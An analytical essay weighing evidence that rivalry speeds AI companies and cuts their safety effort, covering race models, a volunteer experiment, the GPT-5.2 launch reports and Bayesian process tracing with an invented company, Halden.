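Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a smaller change. They lower the 4 to a 3, because the winner of a race might not dominate the loser, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing is dangerous. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is true only in a narrow sense, because with their numbers a country still never does worse by racing. It does equally well either way if its opponent holds back, and better by racing if its opponent races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn readers not to rely much on anything about the numbers except their order.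 The order is enough to show whether a strategy is dominant, but the two-thirds threshold also depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a game between two states and find four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both do one or the other depending on trust, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The outcome depends on how bad losing control of the AI would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is, and how sure the states are that it can be built at all. Roussel and colleagues stress that players act on the payoffs they perceive, so two companies could hold back just because both overestimate a danger.

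The arithmetic doesn't show whether the right number is 4 or 2. Finding out requires evidence about customers, contracts and how quickly rivals copy. The sales data from OpenRouter help with part of the table, because they show how quickly a model loses customers when rivals release better ones. They help much less with the 3, because frontier companies have never all held back at once, so nobody has seen what they would earn if they did.

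### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level, $s$, and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

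A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. Here $e$ stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At $e=0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill varies at random between 0 and $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of the $n$ teams cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

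$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. When $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, for a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, for an 80% chance. If the five teams mind losing only a fifth as much, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

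Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when every team can see every team's skill. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by $e$, so it takes large risks when a rival is close behind. With two teams and the same values as before, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The paper is weak evidence for the fourth of the five claims, that competition reduces safety effort, because a trade-off between speed and safety is one of its assumptions. A team in the model can't hire more engineers and keep the same eight weeks of testing, as Halden did earlier. The model does show that the teams' attitudes toward losing matter a great deal, even if safety always slows a team down. It doesn't represent time, so it can't show how much faster competition makes anyone.

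### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan's model does include time. Three companies develop AI during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A company that devotes more reaches the end of the period sooner, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies.

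The companies slow down only if delay makes a catastrophe sufficiently less likely. Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard that a company requires before accepting one more month of delay its hurdle:

$$\text{hurdle} = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly discount rate (how much less a company values money that arrives a month later), $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a prize worth half the total and $\kappa$ at 7.5%, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule sets the same research share for every company, none can get ahead, and the hurdle falls to $r$, or 0.25%. The companies then accept a longer delay, cutting research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06% and extending the takeoff period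 from 18 months to 69.

With only one company, the formula also leaves just $r$, so in this model 69 months is the counterfactual pace as well. The comparison is therefore relevant to the third claim, that rivals make companies faster.

But the 18 months is an input. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and then chose the value of $\kappa$ that would make them do so. Nobody measured how much a head start is worth. The 69 months is a result, but it rests on the same inputs. Holding the fitted $\kappa$ fixed or changing it directly shows how sensitive the racing pace is:

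| Assumption | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, three companies | 50% | 18 months |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months |
| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months |
| A head start doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Two companies | 11% | 28 months |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 15 months |

The long delay under a common rule depends on two other modeling choices. First, Gan assumes that safety researchers keep learning during a delay. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and companies wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Second, Gan leaves out what customers pay during the takeoff period, so the companies lose little from delay except through discounting. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the period would last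 30 months.

Gan also considers what happens if only one company slows to the research share set by the common rule. Its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. This supports the fifth claim in that one company's restraint achieves much less than everyone's. But if the inputs are right, a reduction of 18 percentage points is still well worth having.

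### When rivals can't see each other's progress

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leading company's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a disaster that would end their profits.

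If this risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or slow to match progress on safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. That result counts against an unconditional version of the fifth claim, since a company can sometimes be better off slowing alone, though only if its leaders think a disaster is likely enough and would hurt the company itself.

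Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company keeps its models hidden for a fixed time before release. Say this period is six months, and Halden and its rival have agreed to work at half speed. Halden could secretly return to full speed and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival noticed. The rival could speed up in response, but Halden would keep its lead.

In the model, the length of time that progress stays hidden affects whether companies can sustain a joint slowdown only when risk is intermediate. At low risk they can't sustain one, and at high risk they can however long models stay hidden. At intermediate risk they can if the hidden period is short enough. Even then, they may still race, because racing together is also stable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could help by revealing progress before release.

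This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another later, so seeing a close rival only makes cutting corners more tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival stops cooperating, but only after they see it. Frontier companies watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to a lasting slowdown, though Armstrong and colleagues' may fit a final sprint. Being able to check on a rival also mattered in the early-warning model of two labs.

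### Three hundred and forty volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against another participant's company. The game came from *To regulate or not* (2019), which used a model because there weren't enough data about real AI races.

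In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a "setback". The setback was more likely the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. A hundred points were worth £2. Everyone who finished received £2, plus a bonus of up to £5 that included their winnings.

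Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it about 56% of the time. Players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference may partly reflect who was playing, because 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

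The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned as tests. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 65% chance if the opponent had just chosen it. The researchers had registered a type of analysis that allows for some groups being more reckless than others throughout. In that type of analysis, the chance is 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

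The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still, though the effect may well be real. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

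Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen Unsafe less often without one. They might have chosen it just as often for the extra points. A control group could have tested this by playing alone for the same prize, awarded for reaching a set number of steps. Fernández Domingos and Han write that "direct empirical evidence remains limited" on whether competition makes technology developers take more risks, and their experiment adds little to that evidence.

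### From volunteers to executives

The volunteers had little at stake. Choosing Unsafe earned a player about 3 pence more per round, and the prize was £2. Larger stakes could make people more careful because they have more to lose, or more reckless because they have more to win. The size of the effect therefore can't be applied to an executive deciding on a launch worth billions.

A bigger problem is that the instructions told players they were in a race for "technological supremacy" and labeled the choices SAFE and UNSAFE. Players could also see exactly how far their rival had got and how much risk it had taken. An executive has to judge from rumors and product launches whether there is a race at all, and nobody labels the options. The second claim, about felt pressure, needs evidence that executives believe they are in a race, but the experiment gave its volunteers that belief.

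The risks also differ, because a setback in the game hurt only that player, while an AI accident could harm millions of people who had no say. Because other people would be harmed, some executives would take greater risks and some would be more careful. Executives also answer to boards, lawyers and regulators and have months to change their minds, whereas the volunteers, whose average age was 28, had two minutes per choice.

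The general tendency to take more risks when a rival does might carry over to companies. If people do this over pennies, against a stranger they will never meet, it probably isn't peculiar to technology executives. But the volunteers may have been copying their opponent or getting even, while a company might do it for fear of losing customers.

A better experiment would recruit managers who set release dates and ask each of them how many days of testing a nearly finished model needs. All would read the same description of the model, but a randomly chosen half would also read that a rival is launching in ten days. If that half chose less testing on average, the news about the rival would be the reason. The decision would still be hypothetical, but the managers would have experience making similar ones.

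Language models are a poor substitute for either group. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. A model could recite the rules and still lose track of the score, and presenting the same game differently could change its later choices. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as replacements for people, and they note that the game "does not model a real AI company in full".

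### Which of the five claims can this work support?

None of this work is evidence that moving first is rewarded, because the researchers assumed that it is. Companies in Gan's model compete for a prize, those in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn more as they pull ahead, and the experiment's rules awarded the winning volunteer £2. The models also aren't evidence that companies feel pressure, since they describe choices and not states of mind. The experiment shows at most that people who already believe they are racing may react to a rival.

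The models are more useful for the other three claims, provided their results are read as conditional. If a head start is worth as much as Gan supposes, and delay gives safety researchers time to learn, then rivals could make companies several times faster. If safety work slows companies down and they badly want to avoid losing, competition will tend to reduce safety effort. And if the payoffs look like those in the first table, no company will slow down unless something changes the payoffs. Evidence for each of these conditions has to come from outside the model. An experiment could test the claim about safety effort more directly, but it would need a group without rivals and, ideally, participants who make such decisions professionally.

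Without that evidence, the existence of a model in which companies race has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An economist could have written the model whether or not real companies race, and could have changed a few payoffs to get a model in which companies don't race. A model becomes stronger evidence when it correctly predicts something its author didn't use to build it. Gan fitted the value of a head start to an assumed pace, so the pace can't test the model. But the fitted value also implies that a company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the commercial prize 55% of the time. If companies with a lead that long nearly always kept their customers, or hardly ever did, the fitted value would be wrong, and the same calculation could no longer produce both the 18 and the 69 months.

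## How should different kinds of evidence be combined?

Press reports, safety policies, insiders' accounts, release dates and formal models each give only partial support to the third of the five claims, that rivals make AI companies move faster. Anyone assessing that claim has to combine them.

Political scientists have the same problem when they ask why a particular war began or a particular law passed, since they can't rerun history without one of the causes. Many use process tracing, in which they list the possible explanations of a single case, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it.

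### Hoops and smoking guns

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, judges a piece of evidence by whether the explanation had to produce it and whether anything else could have. This gives four kinds of test:

- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. A murder suspect who was out of the state that day is innocent, but one who was in town may be innocent too.
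- Passing a smoking-gun test is strong support, but failing one does little harm. Someone holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is very probably guilty, but a suspect nobody saw with a gun could still have fired it.
- A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way, as when a bank's camera films the robbers' faces.
- A straw in the wind settles nothing either way, though it can still count for something alongside other evidence.

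Van Evera says that political scientists mostly have to work with straw-in-the-wind evidence. People who study AI companies do too, but for the third claim there is at least one good example of each of the first two tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 provides the hoop test, which rules out one version of the claim, that Google frightened OpenAI into producing a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, ten days after Sam Altman declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3. For this version to be true, OpenAI must have done most of the work after Google's release. But *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that customers had been testing the model for "several weeks", and that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building it for "many months". OpenAI's executives presumably didn't want to look panicked, but the testers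 included Notion, Shopify and Zoom, any of which could have contradicted them.

Other versions are still possible. OpenAI may have expected Gemini 3 long before it came out and planned accordingly. It may also have had a finished model and launched it early because of Google. This second version requires that OpenAI had planned a later date, and The Verge, a technology site, reported that it had, so the version passes its hoop test. Passing is only weak evidence, because companies also move launches forward when the work goes well. Simo said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week.

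The best candidate for conclusive evidence of competitive pressure is a 2019 email sent just before Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. The four-page email had the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI" (Confino, 2024). Quartz quotes technology chief Kevin Scott's estimate that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, and chief executive Satya Nadella's reply that the email explained "why I want us to do this".

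Nadella would probably not have written that if fear of Google had nothing to do with the investment. The absence of such an email, though, would be only weak evidence against the third claim, because few companies' private messages ever become public. Even as a smoking gun, the email has limits. Nadella's wording suggests he already wanted the deal, and Microsoft also gained a large cloud customer. The email also concerns only one decision, made more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

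People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about which kind of test it is. Historians have argued over a meeting in December 1912 at which Kaiser Wilhelm II talked of war with his military leaders. Some saw a plot to start a war, and others pointed out that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean. The same dispute arises over Altman's memo, since a chief executive who declares a code red once or twice a year may just be motivating staff. Van Evera's other example is the theory that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898. No diary or letter mentions a conspiracy, but that refutes the theory only if conspirators would have written about it. Managers who shortened a safety test because of a rival might also avoid putting the reason in writing.

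### From named tests to numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the four names because evidence comes in every degree of strength. They prefer to use the likelihood ratio directly, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. One of their examples comes from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, who illustrated a smoking-gun test with evidence that has a 20% chance of turning up if an explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false, a ratio of 4. Someone who starts at even odds should become 80% confident after finding this evidence, but should drop only to 46% after looking and not finding it. A smoking gun should change confidence more when it is found than when it isn't, as this evidence does, but Fairfield and Charman consider a ratio of 4 too weak to deserve the name.

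They measure strength in decibels, as engineers do with sound:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = 10 \log_{10}(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive.

The ratio also depends on which alternative explanation is being compared. If police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene, and the only other suspect is a stranger to him, the glove is strong evidence against him. The glove is much weaker evidence if the other suspect is his bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Fairfield and Charman found a large difference like this when they studied why Chile's right-wing opposition let the government abolish a tax break for the rich in 2005. Officials said the right had blocked the change several times before. Fairfield and Charman preferred the explanation that a public appeal about inequality had forced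 the right to give way. They judged that the earlier refusals favored this explanation by 30 decibels over the idea that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, since those institutions hadn't changed. But the refusals favored it by only 3 decibels over the idea that the right's wealthy supporters now had less to lose.

The claim that rivals make AI companies faster has to be compared with a specific alternative. A launch one week after a rival's would be mildly surprising if companies hurried because customers pay for better models, but not at all surprising if both companies had been waiting for the same late shipment of chips.

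### A worked example

Take Halden, the invented AI company, and compare two explanations of its speed. In the first, close rivals make it faster. In the second, it would have moved just as fast without them, because its customers pay far more for better models. Suppose a reader considers the two equally likely at first and then learns four things:

1. Halden's chief executive says in an interview that competition sets its schedule.
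2. Its safety policy says it may stop holding back if a rival doesn't hold back too.
3. A leaked message says it moved a launch forward because of a rival.
4. Its launches tend to come soon after rivals' launches.

The evidence in the first case is that the chief executive *said* this. Fairfield and Charman recommend describing testimony that way because the speaker may have a reason to say the same thing whichever explanation is true. The ratios below are invented.

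| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Executive's statement | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Policy clause | 3 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Leak | 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Release timing | 1.5 | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |

Each row multiplies the odds by the new ratio. To turn odds of 13.5 to 1 into a probability, divide 13.5 by 14.5.

Four pieces of evidence, none of them strong, have moved the reader from 50% to 93%. This is the main reason to combine evidence, but also a reason for suspicion, because nobody in the example has seen Halden's launch schedule. The evidence totals about 11 decibels, far short of 30. The starting point also matters, since a skeptic who accepted all four ratios but began at 4 to 1 against would end at 77%.

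Every ratio in the table is also above 1, so each row raises the odds. A fair calculation has to include evidence that lowers them. If Halden denied that a rival had affected its latest launch date, the denial might have a ratio of 0.8, which is close to 1 because companies tend to deny such things whether or not they are true. The odds would fall to 10.8 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

### Counting one leak five times

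Suppose five articles report Halden's leaked message, and the reader gives each a ratio of 2. The leak then contributes $2^5 = 32$ where it should contribute 2:

$$1.5 \times 3 \times 32 \times 1.5 = 216$$

Odds of 216 to 1 are a probability above 99%. The reader has gone from fairly confident to nearly certain without learning anything new.

The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the target to 9 December because of Google. Within days, the report had spread to four other articles. Three of them credit The Verge: BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025), and Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* gives the same target date and also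 says the launch was moved up from later in the month, but it attributes the plan to "sources close to OpenAI's internal plans" and doesn't mention The Verge, so a reader could easily take it for a second leak.

BGR also mentions a Wall Street Journal report, based on Altman's memo, that a new reasoning model was due that week. This is partly separate evidence of when OpenAI meant to launch. But the report, as BGR describes it, includes no mention of a changed date, so it adds little support for the claim that Google's release changed OpenAI's timing.

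Researchers should generally ask how surprising each new piece of evidence would be to someone who already knew the earlier pieces. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a researcher in December the same story that a newspaper had printed in May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read the article. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who told a researcher in January that competition from Google had hurried the release of GPT-5.2 might be repeating a report in The Verge.

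The rule applies to the other rows of the table too. A chief executive who has approved a policy clause about rivals will probably say similar things in interviews. Once the reader knows about the clause, the ratio for the interview should be closer to 1.1 than to 1.5. Using 1.1 would reduce the total from 13.5 to 9.9.

### When the policy clause serves the company

The policy clause has the highest ratio in the table, and it is also the easiest to challenge. A ratio of 3 means that a company hurried by rivals would be three times as likely to write the clause as one that would have moved just as fast anyway. But the second company might like the clause just as much, because it gives the company permission to go ahead and someone else to blame. If that consideration halves the ratio to 1.5, and everything else stays as it was in the table, the result is

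$$1.5 \times 1.5 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 6.75$$

or about 87%.

Even 1.5 may be too high. Halden's clause, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's real ones, describes what the company might do in the future, so it is weak evidence of whether Halden has already sped up.

### The objection that the ratios are guesses

Nobody measured any of these ratios, so the final 93% is a guess. Fairfield and Charman largely share this concern. They write that in qualitative work "probabilities cannot be unambiguously specified", and they warn that a number may only disguise the vagueness of a word like "probably". Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They also found that a day or two of training wasn't enough to teach the method, and that students' reasoning could get worse before it got better. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a later reply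 to scholars who doubted the method was worth the effort, is more positive about its value for this kind of research.

The best defense is that people who weigh evidence without numbers are guessing too, only less visibly. With numbers, they can try a range for each guess and see which one matters most. These ranges are also invented, and each row changes one ratio while leaving the other three as they were in the worked example:

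| Evidence | Range for the ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's statement | 1 to 2 | 90% to 95% |
| Policy clause | 1 to 5 | 82% to 96% |
| Leak | 1.5 to 3 | 91% to 95% |
| Release timing | 1 to 2 | 90% to 95% |

The policy clause makes the most difference, so two people who disagree about Halden should probably argue about that first. They might check whether companies without close rivals write similar clauses. Fairfield and Charman think the method is most useful for finding where a disagreement lies. Two people might agree on every ratio and differ only in their starting estimates, in which case arguing about the leak would be a waste of time.

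But the ranges are guesses too, and Fairfield and Charman say that using a range "simply relocates the arbitrariness". Someone who is overconfident about the leak will give it a narrow range, and the table will make the leak look unimportant. When all four ratios vary together, the answer runs from 60% to 98%, so we can conclude little more than that the claim is more likely than not. No range can account for an explanation that nobody thought to include, such as the late chips.

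Adding up weak evidence can also mislead. Fairfield and Charman point out that natural scientists trust many noisy measurements to produce a clear signal only when they understand the errors well. The errors in interviews and leaks are rarely understood that well. If all four of Halden's ratios are slightly too high for the same reason, perhaps because the reader already believes in the race, multiplying them makes the error worse. If each should have been a third lower, the total would fall from 13.5 to about 2.7, which is a probability of 73%.

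Four fairly weak pieces of evidence favor the claim, and the result depends most on how to read the policy clause. That is a better summary than the 93%, which shouldn't go into a headline.

### Why claims 4 and 5 need their own calculation

Suppose the reader accepts the 93% anyway. It is tempting to carry that confidence over to the fourth claim, that competition reduces safety effort, and to the fifth, that no company can slow down alone. But each ratio belongs to one claim. The same four pieces of evidence might do this for the other two, again with invented ratios and even odds at the start:

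| Evidence | Claim 3: faster | Claim 4: less safety effort | Claim 5: can't slow alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's statement | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Policy clause | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Leak | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Release timing | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting probability | 93% | 66% | 57% |

The release dates have a ratio of 1 for the fourth claim because Halden could launch soon after a rival with or without shortening its tests. The leaked message has a slightly higher ratio because launching earlier than planned sometimes means shortening a test.

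Certainty about the third claim wouldn't be enough either. If half the companies that rivals speed up also cut their safety effort, a 93% chance that rivals sped Halden up gives only about a 47% chance that they sped it up and it also cut its safety effort.

The evidence on GPT-5.2 has the same gap. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some employees apparently wanted to delay the release for more development. This is some evidence that OpenAI gave something up by rushing, but the employees may have wanted a better product rather than longer safety testing. Simo told reporters that OpenAI was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety". An executive would say that on launch day in any case, and a model can score better on safety benchmarks even if the company spent less time testing it.

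As for the fifth claim, if The Verge was right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by less than three weeks. This shows what OpenAI chose to do, but nobody has reported what it would have lost by waiting until late December. The Microsoft email is slight evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Scott estimated that Microsoft had fallen years behind Google, yet it could still afford to spend $1 billion on catching up. A similar delay might hurt OpenAI and Anthropic far more, since they have no products like Windows or Office to support them, but we would need evidence about their customers and cash to know.

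## How much detailed argument does the claim need?

Most people who say that AI companies are racing do so in one sentence. Tracing every leak to its origin and comparing planned with actual launch dates would take months, and few people would read the whole analysis.

Some writers treat the claim as common knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states as fact that companies rush out releases when competitors announce breakthroughs, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns more cautiously of a "real risk" that competition will cause a race to the bottom, and supports this in a few lines with the companies' huge valuations, the rising pay of their staff and OpenAI's charter. Both also cite Amanda Askell and colleagues, who argued mainly from economic theory.

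There is a good case for arguing the claim briefly. People rarely ask for proof that supermarkets watch each other's prices, and AI company leaders say openly that they watch their rivals. A writer who had to prove competitive pressure every time would have little room for the main subject, and opponents of a proposal could stall it by asking for more evidence.

The case for a full argument is that so much AI policy rests on the claim. If each writer gives it one sentence and cites another writer's sentence, nobody checks it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports this view by requiring evidence of competition's effects in the particular setting. Fernández Domingos and Han also support it in effect, having found little direct evidence that competition makes developers take more risks.

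Each side is right about some of the five claims. It is close to common knowledge that AI companies feel pressure, but not that they have shortened safety tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says "often", which is a claim about frequency and needs a count to support it.

### A question on the Effective Altruism Forum

In June 2023 an anonymous group posted *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. The post was about Conjecture, a London AI safety startup. One criticism was that Conjecture's chief executive had worsened race dynamics by helping to found an open-source research group from which another company, Stability AI, recruited much of its first team. The critics thought one more company aiming at AGI would probably make the race worse, but they didn't explain how.

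A commenter asked whether there was a "canonical discussion" of race dynamics, and whether there was evidence that, say, Anthropic's existence had brought OpenAI more funding. The commenter also sketched an argument that competition might slow progress. Bell Labs made great advances in information technology under a telephone monopoly. Rival companies have to split the available funding, and cheap alternatives reduce the profits that would justify a very large investment. The commenter didn't know which side the evidence supported, but had noticed "a background assumption" that competition and faster progress always go together. As of April 2024, the thread showed no reply.

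This was a fair request, because the post advised readers where to work and whom to fund, and race dynamics were among its reasons. Conjecture's leaders also disputed the explanation, replying that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence "because they want to", not because investors or the market demanded it. They were defending their own company, but their explanation is a serious alternative, since OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing AGI years before chatbots had a mass market.

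The same reply quoted an Anthropic pitch deck, which predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Quoting that line alone would not prove that the first company wins everything, because it comes from a sales pitch to investors, and in November 2026 Amodei still put the American frontier companies only a few months apart.

Someone could now give the commenter a partial answer. The best evidence that one AI company brought another more funding concerns a different pair, because worry about Google helped persuade Microsoft to put its first $1 billion into OpenAI. For Anthropic's effect on OpenAI there are mostly opinions:

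- Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". This is evidence of what he feared, though the story flatters Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so nobody learned what an earlier Claude would have done.
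- *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a post on LessWrong, considered it unlikely that Claude 3 would make OpenAI release its next model sooner. But the post allowed that OpenAI might invest less in alignment because of it. In that case competition would reduce safety effort without making anyone faster.
- Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, expects each Anthropic release to bring one from OpenAI soon afterwards, and the reverse, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. He is well placed to watch launches, but a launch can move without the research behind it getting any faster.

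The argument about shared investment looks weaker than it did in 2023. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so investors can evidently fund several companies at once, though a single company might have raised even more. But the commenter's general doubt was sound. In one version of Gan's model, where each company's most advanced AI carries a fixed danger, adding companies can lower the share of computing power each devotes to research, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

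### The missing step in Russell's opinion

An argument's length doesn't show whether it includes every step that matters. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), using the example of a man named Harry. The second column's definitions of the six parts are based on *The Toulmin pattern*, a summary from Dstl, the British defense ministry's research laboratory. The last column applies the parts to Stuart Russell's opinion about incentives, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it.

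| Part | What it is | Harry | Russell's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Harry is a British subject | AI companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI, despite the safety risks |
| Data | The facts behind it | Harry was born in Bermuda | Private investors have put massive sums into AI |
| Warrant | Why those facts support the claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | None given in the order |
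| Backing | Why the warrant deserves trust | British nationality law | Russell's long experience of AI and his safety policy work |
| Qualifier | How strongly the data support the claim | "Presumably" | None given in the order |
| Rebuttal | When the warrant fails | Both his parents were foreigners | None given in the order |

"Very strong" looks like a qualifier, but it describes the incentives and not how sure Russell is that they exist.

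Arguments for this claim usually don't explain why the evidence supports it. Large investment shows that people expect AI to be profitable, but not that a company will press on *despite the risks*. Investors also put enormous sums into aircraft, and aircraft makers have excellent reasons to prevent crashes. An argument based on investment therefore has to explain why AI is different.

One explanation is that an AI company wouldn't pay for most of the harm it caused. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, is worth $50 billion and could earn $2 billion by launching a model now. The model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion, fifty times what Halden would earn. But Halden can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, and launching is still profitable. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

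That supplies the warrant for "despite the safety risks", but it doesn't involve rivals, so Halden would launch even if it were a monopoly. To show competitive pressure, the argument needs a second warrant, that Halden would lose the reward by waiting. Russell offered one when he testified at the trial that the first company to reach AGI would have a very big advantage. The rebuttal comes from Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that leads in AI last.

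The half of the opinion that concerns governments had neither data nor a warrant, but some data is available. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces an account by journalists of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, who kept returning to the danger of China getting ahead.

### What sets the length

Of the five claims, the ones about incentive and felt pressure need the least argument. Sales data are directly relevant to the incentive, and executives can report the pressure they feel. The other three claims need more because they involve a comparison with something nobody has observed, such as OpenAI's schedule in a world without Google, and writers have to explain what they are using in its place.

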